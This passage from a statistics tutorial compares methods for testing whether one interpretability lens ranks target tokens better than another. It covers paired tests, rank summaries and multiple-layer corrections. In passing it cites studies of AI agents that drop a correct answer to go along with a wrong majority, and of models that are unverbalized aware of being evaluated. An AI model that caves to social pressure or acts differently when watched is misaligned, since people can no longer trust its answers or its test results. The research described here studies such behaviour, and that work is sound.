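This calculation assumes under the null hypothesis that the differences are symmetric around zero, so a lead of any given size is equally likely for either lens. This is a stronger assumption than each lens having an even chance of winning. Suppose each lens wins 12 of 24 prompts, but every J-lens win is larger than every logit lens win. The sign test gives p = 1, while the Wilcoxon test gives about 0.04. The Wilcoxon result is evidence against symmetry, but it isn't evidence that the J-lens wins more often.

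The sign-flip permutation test uses the sizes of the differences as well as their signs. The researcher keeps the sizes, reverses the signs in every possible combination, and finds the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The J-lens's leads in the table add up to 18 doublings and its loss is 8, for a net lead of 10. Of the 1,024 combinations, 452 give a net difference of at least 10 in either direction, so p = 0.44. On raw ranks, the loss of 1,020 places is larger than all the other differences combined, so every combination gives an average at least as far from zero as the real one, and p = 1.

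The paired bootstrap gives an interval for the average difference. It works like the Multi-Bootstrap but resamples only the prompts, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting averages form the interval. For the table, the average lead is 0.83 doublings, with an interval of about −1.0 to 2.1. That range runs from ranks half as good as the logit lens's to ranks about four times as good. The interval is wide largely because prompt 12 is missing from about a third of the samples and appears more than once in a quarter of them.

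| Method | What it uses | Result on the invented table |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | The winner of each pair | p = 0.021 |
| Wilcoxon | The order of the differences, in doublings | p = 0.088 |
| Sign-flip permutation | The average lead, in doublings | p = 0.44 |
| McNemar | Hits and misses at a cutoff of 10 | p = 0.625 |
| Sign-flip permutation | The average difference in raw ranks | p = 1 |
| Paired bootstrap | The average lead, in doublings | 0.83, interval −1.0 to 2.1 |

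The tests disagree mostly because they give prompt 12 different weights. It counts for one of ten signs in the sign test, 10 of 55 points in the Wilcoxon test, 8 of 26 doublings in the first permutation test, and 83 percent of the total difference in raw ranks. McNemar's p-value is high because that test uses only four pairs. Together, the results support the claim that the J-lens usually ranks the target higher on prompts like these, but not that it ranks the target higher on average. A researcher should choose between these claims before seeing the ranks, since otherwise it is easy to pick the test with the smallest p-value. It would also help to find out what went wrong on prompt 12.

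The choice between a cutoff and the full ranks can reverse the direction of a result. In *Silent Dissent*, AI agents gave in to a majority that asserted a wrong answer, and the lenses were scored on finding an unspoken entity behind the agent's original answer. The main score was how often this entity reached the top 100, minus the same figure for an unrelated control entity. On Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, the J-lens scored 0.24 and the logit lens 0.05 on the agents that gave in, with a paired bootstrap interval of 0.14 to 0.25 for the difference. A second analysis used no cutoff and compared the log10 ranks of the entity and the control. The logit lens did slightly better in this analysis, by 0.07, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.19. Both lenses ranked the entity above the control, but the logit lens mostly did so outside the top 100.

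Bootstrap intervals depend on what the researcher resamples. The same study first resampled individual records, many of which shared an entity. For Qwen3.5-4B, this gave the J-lens's score an interval of 0.78 to 0.92. Resampling whole entities, of which there were only 18, widened it to 0.67 to 0.92. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous content that safety training may leave inside a model, used 5,000 bootstrap draws over 800 prompts, but had one training run at each model size. Its intervals therefore show how the results would vary with new prompts for those runs.

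The bootstrap can also be overconfident in small samples, because it only resamples the observed differences. In the Minerva-7B comparison, the logit lens never won, so no resample can contain a win for it. Resampling the 29 errors gives an interval of about 3 to 28 percentage points for the J-lens's advantage. This interval excludes zero, but the exact test, which is safer with only a handful of discordant pairs, gives p = 0.125.

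### Training seeds as pairs

The same tests apply when the pairs are training runs. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, but assigned the rewards by coin flip. In some runs, the model still got much better at arithmetic. They tested each model on 200 questions, but their unit of replication was the training seed.

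They used sign-flip permutation tests for differences in scores, exact McNemar tests for yes/no outcomes, and sign tests for whether scores rose or fell. They reported ties but left them out of the sign tests. They also noted that the permutation test needs symmetric differences or interchangeable conditions, and that equal means are not enough. Interchangeability is a natural null hypothesis for a treatment that might do nothing, but less so for two lenses, which transform the activation differently by design.

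One of their experiments trained the open model OLMo-2 on questions made of random tokens. In one condition, a standard maths instruction surrounded the tokens, and in the other there were only tokens. Mao and colleagues ran 32 seeds in each condition and paired them by seed number. Three comparisons show how much the result depends on the outcome:

- The size of the change in accuracy, up or down, was larger with the instruction for all 32 seeds, so p = 2^(−31), or about 5 × 10^(−10).
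- Accuracy changed by more than 10 percentage points in 16 runs with the instruction and in none without it, so p = 0.00003.
- Accuracy improved by more than 10 points in four runs with the instruction and in none without it, so p = 0.125.

There is very strong evidence that the instruction made training change the model more. The evidence that it made large improvements more common is as weak as in the Minerva-7B comparison, because both split four to zero.

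In another experiment, the sign test and the bootstrap disagreed in the opposite way from the invented table. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. They repeated this 16 times. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained more than the earlier one in 11 of the 16 pairs, and the sign test gave p = 0.21. But its average advantage was 10.7 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval of 3.3 to 19.0.

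The difference arises because the later checkpoint won four pairs by more than 33 points, while none of its five losses was larger than 5.5 points. On these 16 differences, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of about 0.08 and the sign-flip test gives 0.024. So there is reasonable evidence that the later checkpoint has a higher average gain, driven by a few very successful runs, but little evidence that it would gain more in a typical run.

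### Effect sizes and intervals

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so it should always appear with an effect size and an interval. For a sign test or McNemar's test, the natural effect size is the win probability. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Mao and colleagues used for their success rates, gives an exact interval for it. The interval contains every win probability under which the observed count would not be too extreme in either direction. The table gives these intervals for the results above and for two more comparisons from Davide and Collovà. In both, they edited Minerva-7B's activations to remove the direction that a lens assigns to the false answer, then checked whether the model gave the true one.

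| Comparison | Wins, losses, ties | p | Win probability, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens against logit lens, invented ranks | 9, 1, 2 | 0.021 | 90% (55 to 99.7) |
| J-lens against logit lens, finding suppressed answers | 4, 0, 25 | 0.125 | 100% (40 to 100) |
| J-lens direction against logit lens direction, removal | 3, 2, 20 | 1.00 | 60% (15 to 95) |
| J-lens direction against random direction, removal | 11, 0, 14 | 0.001 | 100% (72 to 100) |
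| Later against earlier OLMo-2 checkpoint | 11, 5, 0 | 0.21 | 69% (41 to 89) |

The interval is especially important when p is large. The three-to-two split has an interval of 15 to 95 percent, so either lens could be much better. Davide and Collovà nevertheless conclude from the split that the choice of lens doesn't matter for removing a falsehood. The lenses did agree on 20 of the 25 prompts, which is better evidence of similarity than the p-value of 1.

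A small p-value can also accompany a trivial effect. At one checkpoint of the small open model SmolLM2, Mao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy in six of eight runs and lowered it in none. The sign test gives p = 0.031 before correction for multiple tests, but the average gain was only 1.1 percentage points, or about two questions out of 200. An even chance of rising or falling was also not a sensible null hypothesis, because the checkpoint started at zero percent and its accuracy could not have fallen.

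## Summarising the ranks at each layer

A lens can beat another on nine prompts out of ten and still be useless, for example if it puts the target at rank 40,000 where the other puts it at 60,000. Most studies therefore also report how good the ranks were, usually as one number per lens at each layer. Choosing that number takes care because ranks run from 1 to over 100,000, and a small change matters far more near rank 1. An improvement of nine ranks moves a target at rank 10 to the top of the list, but makes no practical difference to one at rank 50,010.

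### What each summary rewards

*A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) compares several common ways to summarise the ranks produced by programs that rank candidate facts to fill gaps in a database. The same definitions work for lenses. In the table, r is the target's rank on one prompt.

| Summary | Definition | What it rewards |
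|---|---|---|
| Median and quartiles | The ranks halfway, a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted list | Good ranks on a typical prompt; the quartiles show the spread |
| Mean rank | The average of r | Avoiding very bad ranks |
| Geometric mean rank | The average of log r, converted back to a rank | Every halving of a rank equally |
| Mean reciprocal rank | The average of 1/r | Reaching rank 1, or very close to it |
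| pass@k | The share of prompts with r ≤ k | Getting into the top k by any margin |
| Cumulative curve | pass@k for every k | Nothing in particular, since it shows the whole distribution |
| Area under the curve | The area under pass@k plotted against log k, scaled so that a perfect lens scores 1 | Every halving equally, up to the largest k plotted |

As the invented table of 12 prompts showed, the mean depends mostly on the worst ranks. The mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the best ones, since improving from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to a prompt's score, slightly more than improving from 200,000 to 2. Hoyt and colleagues regard the geometric mean as the best compromise between the two. Neither 1/r nor log r is defined at zero, so if a tool counts ranks from 0, 1 must be added to each rank first. The median is still correct when a display stops counting at 999, as long as fewer than half of the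 ranks reach that limit.

Suppose lens A gives ranks 1, 1, 1, 900 and 900 on five prompts, and lens B gives 20, 20, 20, 25 and 25 on the same prompts.

| Summary | Lens A | Lens B | Better lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (quartiles) | 1 (1 to 900) | 20 (20 to 25) | A |
| Prompts won | 3 | 2 | A |
| pass@10 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.60 | 0.05 | A |
| Geometric mean rank | 15.2 | 21.9 | A |
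| Area, with k up to 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.55 | A |
| Mean rank | 360.6 | 22 | B |
| pass@100 | 60% | 100% | B |

Lens A is better for a researcher who reads only the top ten tokens, while B is better for one who uses the lens to shortlist 100 candidates for another program to check. A's cumulative curve is at 60 percent from k = 1 and doesn't rise again until k = 900, whereas B's rises from zero to 100 percent between k = 20 and k = 25. When two such curves cross, which lens looks better depends on k.

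This happens with real data too. The main score in *Silent Dissent*, the unspoken entity's top-k rate minus the control's, changed a great deal with k. These are the J-lens scores for agents that gave in to the majority:

| Model | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

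Three of the models show almost no signal at k = 10, but all four show a clear one at k = 500. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens on Gemma shrank from 0.19 at k = 100 to 0.07 at k = 500. Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 0.85 to 0.70 because the control entity's rate rose by at least 0.15. The target entity's rate cannot fall as k grows, since a token in the top 100 is also in the top 500. The study registered a cutoff of 100 before any test run, after a cutoff of 10 had selected no layers on the development data. That is a reasonable way to choose k, but the results at the other cutoffs are still worth publishing.

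### The area under the curve is an average of logs

Gurnee and colleagues summarised each lens on each of their six prompt sets by the area under pass@k against log k. This number sounds more complicated than it is. For one prompt with rank r, pass@k is 0 until k reaches r and 1 from then on. If the plot ends at k = K, the area is log K − log r. Dividing by log K and averaging over prompts gives:

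`area = 1 − (average of log r) / log K`

Any rank worse than K counts as K. The area is therefore the mean of these capped log ranks, reversed so that higher is better, and it adds no information about the shape of the curve beyond what the mean log rank gives. The area will differ slightly if the plot joins a few values of k with straight lines.

The formula also implies that, when no rank is worse than K, an area larger by d means a geometric mean rank better by a factor of K to the power d. A difference of 0.1 is a factor of 2 if the plot ends at K = 1,000, and about 3.2 if it ends at K = 100,000. Areas from two studies are comparable only if K is the same in both.

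Researchers who study search engines disagree about whether such averages are meaningful. Averaging assumes that equal differences in score represent equal differences in quality. Reciprocal rank makes the step from 1 to 2 as large as the step from 2 to never finding the answer, which is hard to justify. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) reports that Norbert Fuhr firmly held that nobody should compute the mean reciprocal rank, and adds that a geometric mean makes even stronger demands on the scale. *MS MARCO* (2021), an account of a search benchmark that uses mean reciprocal rank as its main measure, describes Tetsuya Sakai's reply that the same reasoning would rule out many other measures that are useful in practice. The paper also concedes that there is no reason to assume the steps are equal.

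For lenses, a log scale treats an improvement in rank from 10 to 1 as equal to one from 10,000 to 1,000. No fact about the model determines whether they should count equally, so the log scale is a choice, though probably a better one than raw ranks for most purposes. A conclusion from log ranks is more convincing if the win count, which needs no scale, also supports it.

### Two medians don't show the pairs

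The most common plot in lens comparisons has layers along the bottom and one line per lens for the median rank. It can point the wrong way even at a single layer. Take these ranks on three prompts:

| Prompt | Lens A | Lens B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | A |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | B |
| Median | 8 | 3 | B |

Lens A wins two of the three prompts but has the worse median. More data would not necessarily resolve this, since a hundred copies of this table would give A 200 wins to B's 100 and leave the medians unchanged. Readers also can't work out the wins from the plot, because if B's ranks had been in the order 9, 2, 3, both medians would be unchanged but A would have won only one prompt.

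The difference between two medians can differ from the median of the paired differences because each median may come from a different prompt. Here A's median comes from prompt 2 and B's from prompt 3. With means, the difference between the two averages always equals the average of the paired differences. A plot of geometric mean ranks therefore shows the average difference correctly, but it doesn't show how much the difference varies from prompt to prompt.

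One way to keep the pairs in a plot is to calculate the paired log-rank difference, log10(rank under B / rank under A), for every prompt at every layer, and draw its median and quartiles with a reference line at zero. In the example, the three values are 0.30, 0.05 and −0.48. The median is slightly above zero, which favours A, but the mean is slightly below zero because B's one win was larger than either of A's. A plot with a dot for each prompt would show A's two smaller wins and B's larger one.

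The other useful plot shows the win share by layer, which is the percentage of prompts that each lens wins. *The Jacobian lens* reports that, on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the J-lens had the better rank for 59.5 percent of the intermediate concepts at layer 17 and for 15.8 percent in the early layers. The second figure is ambiguous because it doesn't separate the logit lens's wins from ties. Three stacked bands for wins, ties and losses would remove the ambiguity. The log-rank plot shows how large the differences in rank are, which the win share leaves out. For a layer of special interest, a scatter plot with one lens's rank on each axis, both logarithmic, shows every pair. Each side of the diagonal contains one lens's wins.

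The GPT-2 post reports median ranks by layer but no win counts. The medians don't show whether a gap at some layer could be due to chance, and a plot with 24 layers gives 24 opportunities to find a gap.

### The best rank over layers

Many studies take the target's best rank across all layers instead of plotting each layer. Gurnee and colleagues count a concept as recovered at k if it is in the top k at any layer, so their pass@k is a different quantity from the pass@k of a single layer. Taking the best rank makes sense because a concept may be readable in only a few layers, as "Spiders" was in the example from Gemma-3-4b, and those layers can differ from prompt to prompt.

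But the best of many ranks is better than a typical one even if the lens is reading nothing. Suppose that the target's rank is random among 50,000 tokens. It reaches the top 100 at a given layer with probability 100/50,000, or 0.2 percent. With 24 independent layers, the probability that it does so at least once is:

`1 − (1 − 100/50,000)^24 = 4.7%`

Extra spellings add further chances. If a researcher accepts any of three tokens, the exponent rises from 24 to 72.

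| Random ranks among 50,000 tokens | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Best of 24 layers | 0.5% | 4.7% | 38% |
| Best of 24 layers and three tokens | 1.4% | 13% | 77% |

Neighbouring layers usually have similar readouts, so the true chance rate for one token lies somewhere between the first two rows. The chance rate matters little at small k but a lot at large k, and therefore for the area under the curve, which includes large k. The natural log of a random rank among V tokens averages about ln V − 1 for a single layer and about ln V − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L) for the best of L independent layers. With 50,000 tokens and a curve that covers all of them, the area expected by chance is 0.09 for one layer and 0.35 for the best of 24. If the curve ends at k = 1,000, the area for the best of 24 drops to about 0.06.

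Taking the best rank also favours a lens whose ranks vary more. Suppose lens A puts the target at rank 100 in all 24 layers, while lens B alternates between 10 and 1,000. Both have a geometric mean of 100, and each has the better rank in half the layers. But B's best rank is ten times better than A's, and B passes at k = 10 where A fails. Best rank may suit a researcher who wants to see the concept at least once, but it doesn't show that B reads a typical layer better.

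Models with more layers also have more chances to pass by luck. Under the same assumptions, an 80-layer model would have a pass@100 of 15 percent by chance. Reading the same number of layers in every model fixes this, and Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers.

One alternative is to average over layers. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) introduced the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network to reduce the build-up of errors. It compared the two lenses on pass@10 averaged over layers, and also showed pass@10 at each layer. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", read at the word "sushi", "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens but only at layer 14 with the J-lens. A best-over-layers score could be the same for both lenses here,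 while an average favours the earlier readout.

Averaging over layers can also dilute a lens's score. If the model holds a concept in only 6 of 24 layers, even a perfect lens scores 25 percent. The result also depends on which layers are averaged, which is presumably why Blank and colleagues give one figure for the first half of the network and another for all of it. *Silent Dissent* averages over a band of layers chosen on development data, which avoids some of the dilution without selecting the best layer separately for each prompt.

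### Control tokens

A researcher can estimate how much of any summary is due to chance by recalculating it for a target that shouldn't be there. The simplest control is a shuffled ranking. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, which scores phrases such as "black hole" alongside single tokens, shuffles the ranking at each layer and then takes the best layer as usual. When the correct phrase was always among the candidates, this control gave an expected top-ten success rate of 0.14 to 0.33 percent across five models. The paper's own method reached 80 to 99 percent, so this kind of chance explains almost none of its result.

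Shuffling is too easy a control, however, because real readouts aren't random. A lens may bring up country names on any geography question, including the wrong countries. A better control is a token of the same kind as the target, with a similar frequency and the same number of accepted spellings, put through the same layer selection. *Silent Dissent* took its control entities from other facts in the same category. On the development data for Qwen3.5-4B, they reached the top 100 in 2 to 5 percent of readings. A random rank would do so less than 0.1 percent of the time for each token tried, so a uniform baseline would have missed nearly all of this background rate.

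With ranks instead of a cutoff, the corrected score for each lens is log(control rank) − log(target rank). The paired comparison then uses the difference between the two lenses' corrected scores. For a pass rate, Hoyt and colleagues suggest a rescaling that sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

`adjusted = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)`

A pass@1,000 of 60 percent sounds respectable. If the control passes 38 percent of the time, the adjusted value is 0.35.

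Another option is to keep the target and change the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text. In two of the tasks, they counted a success if the concept reached rank 1 at any layer and any position. That rule allows a very large number of chances, but the success rate was close to zero without the instruction, which is good evidence that the rule alone wasn't producing the successes.

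### Frequent tokens, split words and spellings

Ranks can be misleading even at one layer, because they depend on every other token's score. Suppose a lens ranks "water" 40th on all prompts, and ranks "Saturn" 200th on prompts about Saturn and 20,000th on most others. Only the rank of "Saturn" gives information about the prompt, yet "water" looks like the more successful target because its raw rank is always better.

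Common tokens often have this kind of advantage, and the GPT-2 post found that part of the score its two lenses share follows token frequency. To check for it, a researcher can compare each target's rank on its own prompt with its rank on the other prompts in the set. This removes any fixed advantage, as well as the fixed disadvantage of ranking below tokens that rank high everywhere. Blank and colleagues call some of these "trash tokens", fragments such as "tav" and "zinho" that fill the J-lens's early readouts and push every real concept down. A researcher can also quickly count how many different tokens reach rank 1 across the prompts. If the same few tokens always rank first, a good average rank probably comes from common targets.

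Words that the model splits into several tokens need a rule, and papers use very different ones. Gurnee and colleagues chose only single-token words for their numerical comparison. *Silent Dissent* takes the best rank among the first tokens of an entity's words. Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, a study of how the logit lens's ranks develop with depth, uses the worst rank among a word's pieces, because a word such as "bioluminescence" isn't settled until its hardest piece is. Rathi's targets are words that follow in the text. The rule would be too strict for an unspoken concept, since the researcher looks for it at one position, where there may be no reason for the later pieces to rank high.

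Using only the first piece is also lenient, because a high rank for "black" supports both "black hole" and "black coffee". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* directly tests how well the first piece stands in for a word, by splitting in two 500 words, such as "airport", that are single tokens in all five of its models. The J-lens direction for the first piece was closest to the right word's own direction in only 29 to 58 percent of cases. A study should therefore report single-token and multi-token targets separately. It should also drop any piece that the target and the control share, as *Silent Dissent* does. Restricting the study to single-token words avoids the problem, but those words tend to be common, so the result may not hold for rarer ones.

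A single word has several tokens, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. On the French prompt about the season after summer in *The Jacobian lens*, the English " autumn" (with a leading space) reached rank 9, while the first piece of the French word with a leading space never ranked better than 999. But the prompt ends in an apostrophe, so the natural continuation has no space, and "automne" without one was the model's fourth choice for the next token. A researcher who tracked only the French form with the space would have missed this.

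A researcher should fix the list of accepted forms, such as "Spiders" and "spider", in advance and give the control a list of the same length. A simple summary is the best rank in the list. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, instead add up the J-lens probabilities of all the words on a list, such as direction words when a model is navigating a grid, and use the sum to find the layer where a signal is strongest. To test how much the choice of words mattered, they removed a random fifth of the list five times, and the strongest layer of GPT-OSS-20B was the same every time. The same check works for ranks. However, a sum of probabilities depends on how sharply the lens concentrates its probability, which can differ between lenses that rank tokens identically.

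Tied scores can also distort the ranks. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, found that published programs handle ties differently. The optimistic rank, which is also Rathi's definition, is 1 plus the number of candidates with strictly higher scores. Under this rule, a broken lens that gives every token the same score ranks the target first on every prompt. The pessimistic rank puts the target last among the candidates with the same score. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the average of the two, which puts the broken lens's target in the middle of the vocabulary. Ties are rare in exact arithmetic, but many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 different values between 8 and 16, so many of a model's 150,000 tokens will share a score. Calculating the lens scores in 32-bit precision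 removes most of these ties.

### Models with different depths and vocabularies

Layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but early in an 80-layer one, so comparisons across models usually use relative depth. If a model has L layers numbered from 0, layer ℓ has depth ℓ/(L − 1). Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens gave its most meaningful readouts between about 38 and 92 percent of the depth of Sonnet 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* applies that range to another model with 63 fitted layers, where it covers roughly layers 24 to 58. Reusing the earlier range fixed the layers without using the new study's labels, so nobody could pick the layers that gave the best result.

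The two ends of the scale need to mean the same thing in every model. Rathi lists 13 layers for GPT-2, which has 12 blocks, and 28 for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 blocks, so apparently only the GPT-2 count includes the input embedding. The resulting shift is small in a deep model but is about 8 percent of the depth in GPT-2.

Two models may also be doing different things at the same relative depth. For two of its models, *Silent Dissent* used one rule to find the layers where the J-lens could read the unspoken entity and clearly beat the logit lens. The rule selected layers 52 to 55 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, or 83 to 87 percent of the depth, and layers 17 to 23 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 55 to 74 percent. Because these ranges don't overlap, averaging the two models at 65 percent depth would combine a layer where the J-lens has a clear advantage with one where it doesn't, and the averaged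 curve could show a broad, weak advantage that neither model has. It's safer to plot each model separately on the relative scale before combining anything. If an average is necessary, dividing the scale into the same number of bins for each model stops the deeper one from counting more.

Vocabulary size also affects what a rank means. Rathi divides each rank by the number of tokens, so 0.01 means rank 503 in GPT-2 and rank 1,519 in Qwen3-0.6B. This is the right scale for comparison with chance. Berrendorf and colleagues point out that a mean rank of 10 may be excellent among a million candidates but is what random scores would give among 20. Ignoring the number of candidates can reverse a comparison. Hoyt and colleagues found that one program had a higher mean reciprocal rank on a data set with 14 candidates than on a far larger one, but scored higher on the larger one after correcting for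 chance.

But dividing the rank by vocabulary size can overcorrect. If the larger vocabulary mostly adds tokens from other languages, and these never rank above the target on English prompts, the target's rank stays the same while the divided rank falls. The lens then looks better although the top of the list hasn't changed. The plain rank is also more relevant to a person who reads the first ten tokens, and reporting both takes little effort.

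Vocabulary size V doesn't affect a comparison of two lenses on one model, because it cancels from the paired difference, log(r_A/V) − log(r_B/V) = log r_A − log r_B. Absolute levels are hard to compare between models, because they depend on how each model splits words into tokens as well as on vocabulary size. A word that is one token in one model may be three in another, so the fairest set of targets contains only words that are single tokens in every model under study.

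## Testing many layers and several models at once

The GPT-2 post found that the J-lens did worse than the other lens at all 11 layers where the two can differ. If each layer were an independent toss of a fair coin, this result would have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)^11, or 0.00098. The layers aren't independent, so that p-value means very little.

### Why layers are not separate trials

Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so whatever raised the target's rank in the logit lens at layer 6 is still in the vector at layer 7, unless the update cancels it. Neighbouring J-lens matrices are also related because, by the chain rule, the Jacobian at one layer on a single prompt equals the Jacobian at the next layer times (I + the derivative of the update). Researchers also usually average the Jacobians over the same texts for every layer, so an unlucky sample of texts affects all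 the matrices.

Results at different layers are also correlated because they come from the same prompts. If the logit lens happens to do well on a set of 60 prompts at one layer, it will probably do well on them at many other layers.

As a simple model, suppose the two lenses are equally good, so each is equally likely to win the first layer. Suppose also that each later layer has the same winner as the one before it with probability q. The chance that the same lens wins all 11 layers is q^10.

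| q | Chance of a sweep |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (coin flips) | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The coin-flip calculation also ignores the number of prompts. A single prompt could give p = 0.00098 when read at 11 layers, and about 2 × 10^(−19) in a 64-layer model. The unit of replication is the prompt, so a valid test must use the variation between prompts. The count of 11 is still useful as a description because it shows that the J-lens's deficit wasn't confined to a few layers.

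### Tests that keep a prompt's layers together

The invented numbers below give the J-lens's lead over the logit lens, in doublings, on six prompts at three neighbouring layers.

| Prompt | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 6 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
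| Average | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.83 | 1.78 |

A two-sided sign test on the 18 pooled cells, with 16 wins and two losses, gives p = 0.0013. But the cells come from only six prompts, and the same test on six prompts cannot give a p-value below 0.031.

The simplest valid analysis is to fix a band of layers in advance and average each prompt's leads within it. This leaves one number per prompt, so any paired test will work. All six averages in the last column are positive, so both the sign test and the sign-flip test give p = 2/64 = 0.031. A single test needs no correction. However, averaging can dilute a lead that exists at only one or two layers, and leads in opposite directions cancel.

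A researcher who doesn't know where to look can use the maximum-statistic test instead:

1. Calculate the average lead at each layer and keep the one furthest from zero. Here it is 2.5, at layer 9.
2. For each prompt, either leave the whole row as it is or reverse the sign of every number in it. Six prompts give 2^6 = 64 combinations.
3. For each combination, recalculate the averages and again keep the one furthest from zero.
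4. The p-value is the share of combinations in which this number is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Only two combinations reach 2.5, the original and the one with every row reversed. Whichever rows change sign, layer 8 averages at most 1.67 and layer 10 at most 1.83. So p = 0.031 for layer 9. The researcher can then delete layer 9 and repeat the steps. Layer 10 also has p = 0.031, and layer 8, tested last, has p = 0.5.

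Hemerik (2026) describes this sequential procedure, called maxT, in *Multiple Testing*. It limits the chance of even one false positive across all the layers to 5 percent. Step 2 is the important part because reversing whole rows preserves the relations between layers. Reversing each cell separately would make the layers independent, so the test would no longer account for those relations.

Brain studies face a similar problem when they test many points in time or space instead of many layers. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, a paper on detecting replayed memories in brain recordings, describes a test that reverses each chosen participant's entire curve over time lags and keeps the largest t-statistic. A t-statistic divides the average by its standard error, which keeps a layer whose leads vary widely from dominating the maximum. In the table, t-statistics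 give the same p-values as averages.

The test assumes that prompts are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, a prompt's whole row is as likely as the same row with every sign reversed. If several prompts share a template, the researcher should reverse the signs of all their rows together. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, describe this for blocks of related brain measurements. With B templates there are 2^B sign combinations, so five templates allow only 32, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625 however many prompts each template has.

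With 60 independent prompts there are more than 10^18 combinations, so researchers draw some at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 draws. The original data should count as one of the combinations, as Winkler and colleagues advise, because otherwise p could be zero. When there are few distinct combinations, the 2026 study relies mainly on an effect-size threshold fixed in advance and treats the test only as support.

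The third option, Holm's correction, needs only a separate p-value for each layer. With m layers, the researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m. If it passes, the next must be at most 0.05/(m − 1), then 0.05/(m − 2), and so on until one fails. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) gives an example with p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. The first two are significant because they are below their limits of 0.017 and 0.025. The Bonferroni correction uses a limit of 0.017 for all three, so only the first would be significant.

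Holm's method keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5 percent, however the results from different layers depend on each other. Suppose N of the null hypotheses are true. The chance that any of their p-values is 0.05/N or less is at most N × 0.05/N, or 5 percent. Otherwise, all of their p-values are above 0.05/N. When the method reaches the first true null hypothesis, at least N hypotheses remain, so the limit is 0.05/N or lower and the method stops without rejecting it.

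In the invented table, the separate sign-flip tests give p-values of 0.5, 0.031 and 0.031. The smallest is above 0.05/3, so Holm's correction finds nothing:

| Analysis | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, no correction | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Maximum statistic | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Holm | 0.50 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The maximum-statistic test usually raises the p-values somewhat, so this example is unusually favourable to it. But it tends to have more power than Holm's method when the layers' results rise and fall together, because the largest of several similar numbers is not much larger than any one of them. Holm's method has to allow for the worst possible dependence between layers. On one larger data set, Hemerik reports 74 rejections with the maximum statistic and 53 with Holm's method.

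### Choosing layers on separate prompts

A common shortcut is to test every layer and report only the one with the smallest p-value. If the tests at 24 layers were independent and the lenses were equally good at each layer, this would produce a "significant" difference at the 5 percent level 71 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^24). Dependence between layers lowers that rate, but it stays above 5 percent unless the tests at all layers always agree on whether the difference is significant.

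The estimated lead at the winning layer is also too large. If every layer's true lead is zero and its average lead has a standard error of 0.1, the best of 24 independent layers will show a lead of about 0.19 on average. The maximum-statistic test corrects the p-value for this, since it repeats the choice of layer in every combination, but it doesn't correct the estimate.

The remedy is to choose the layers on one set of prompts and test them on another. *Silent Dissent* split its facts by unspoken entity, using 30 percent of the entities for development and the rest for testing. Before running any tests on a model, the researchers committed a file listing the layers and hypotheses for that model. They excluded the final layer from every band of layers and averaged each record's score over the band.

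How a researcher chooses the band affects what the result means. The first rule in *Silent Dissent* selected every layer where the J-lens scored at least 0.5 at finding the entity on the development data. This gave layers 23 to 30 of 32 for Qwen3.5-4B, but only layer 62 for Qwen3.6-27B, just before the last layer, where the two lenses did equally well. Before the test run, the researchers therefore wrote a second rule, which required a J-lens score of at least 0.3 and a lead over the logit lens of at least 0.25. This rule gave the band of layers 52 to 55.

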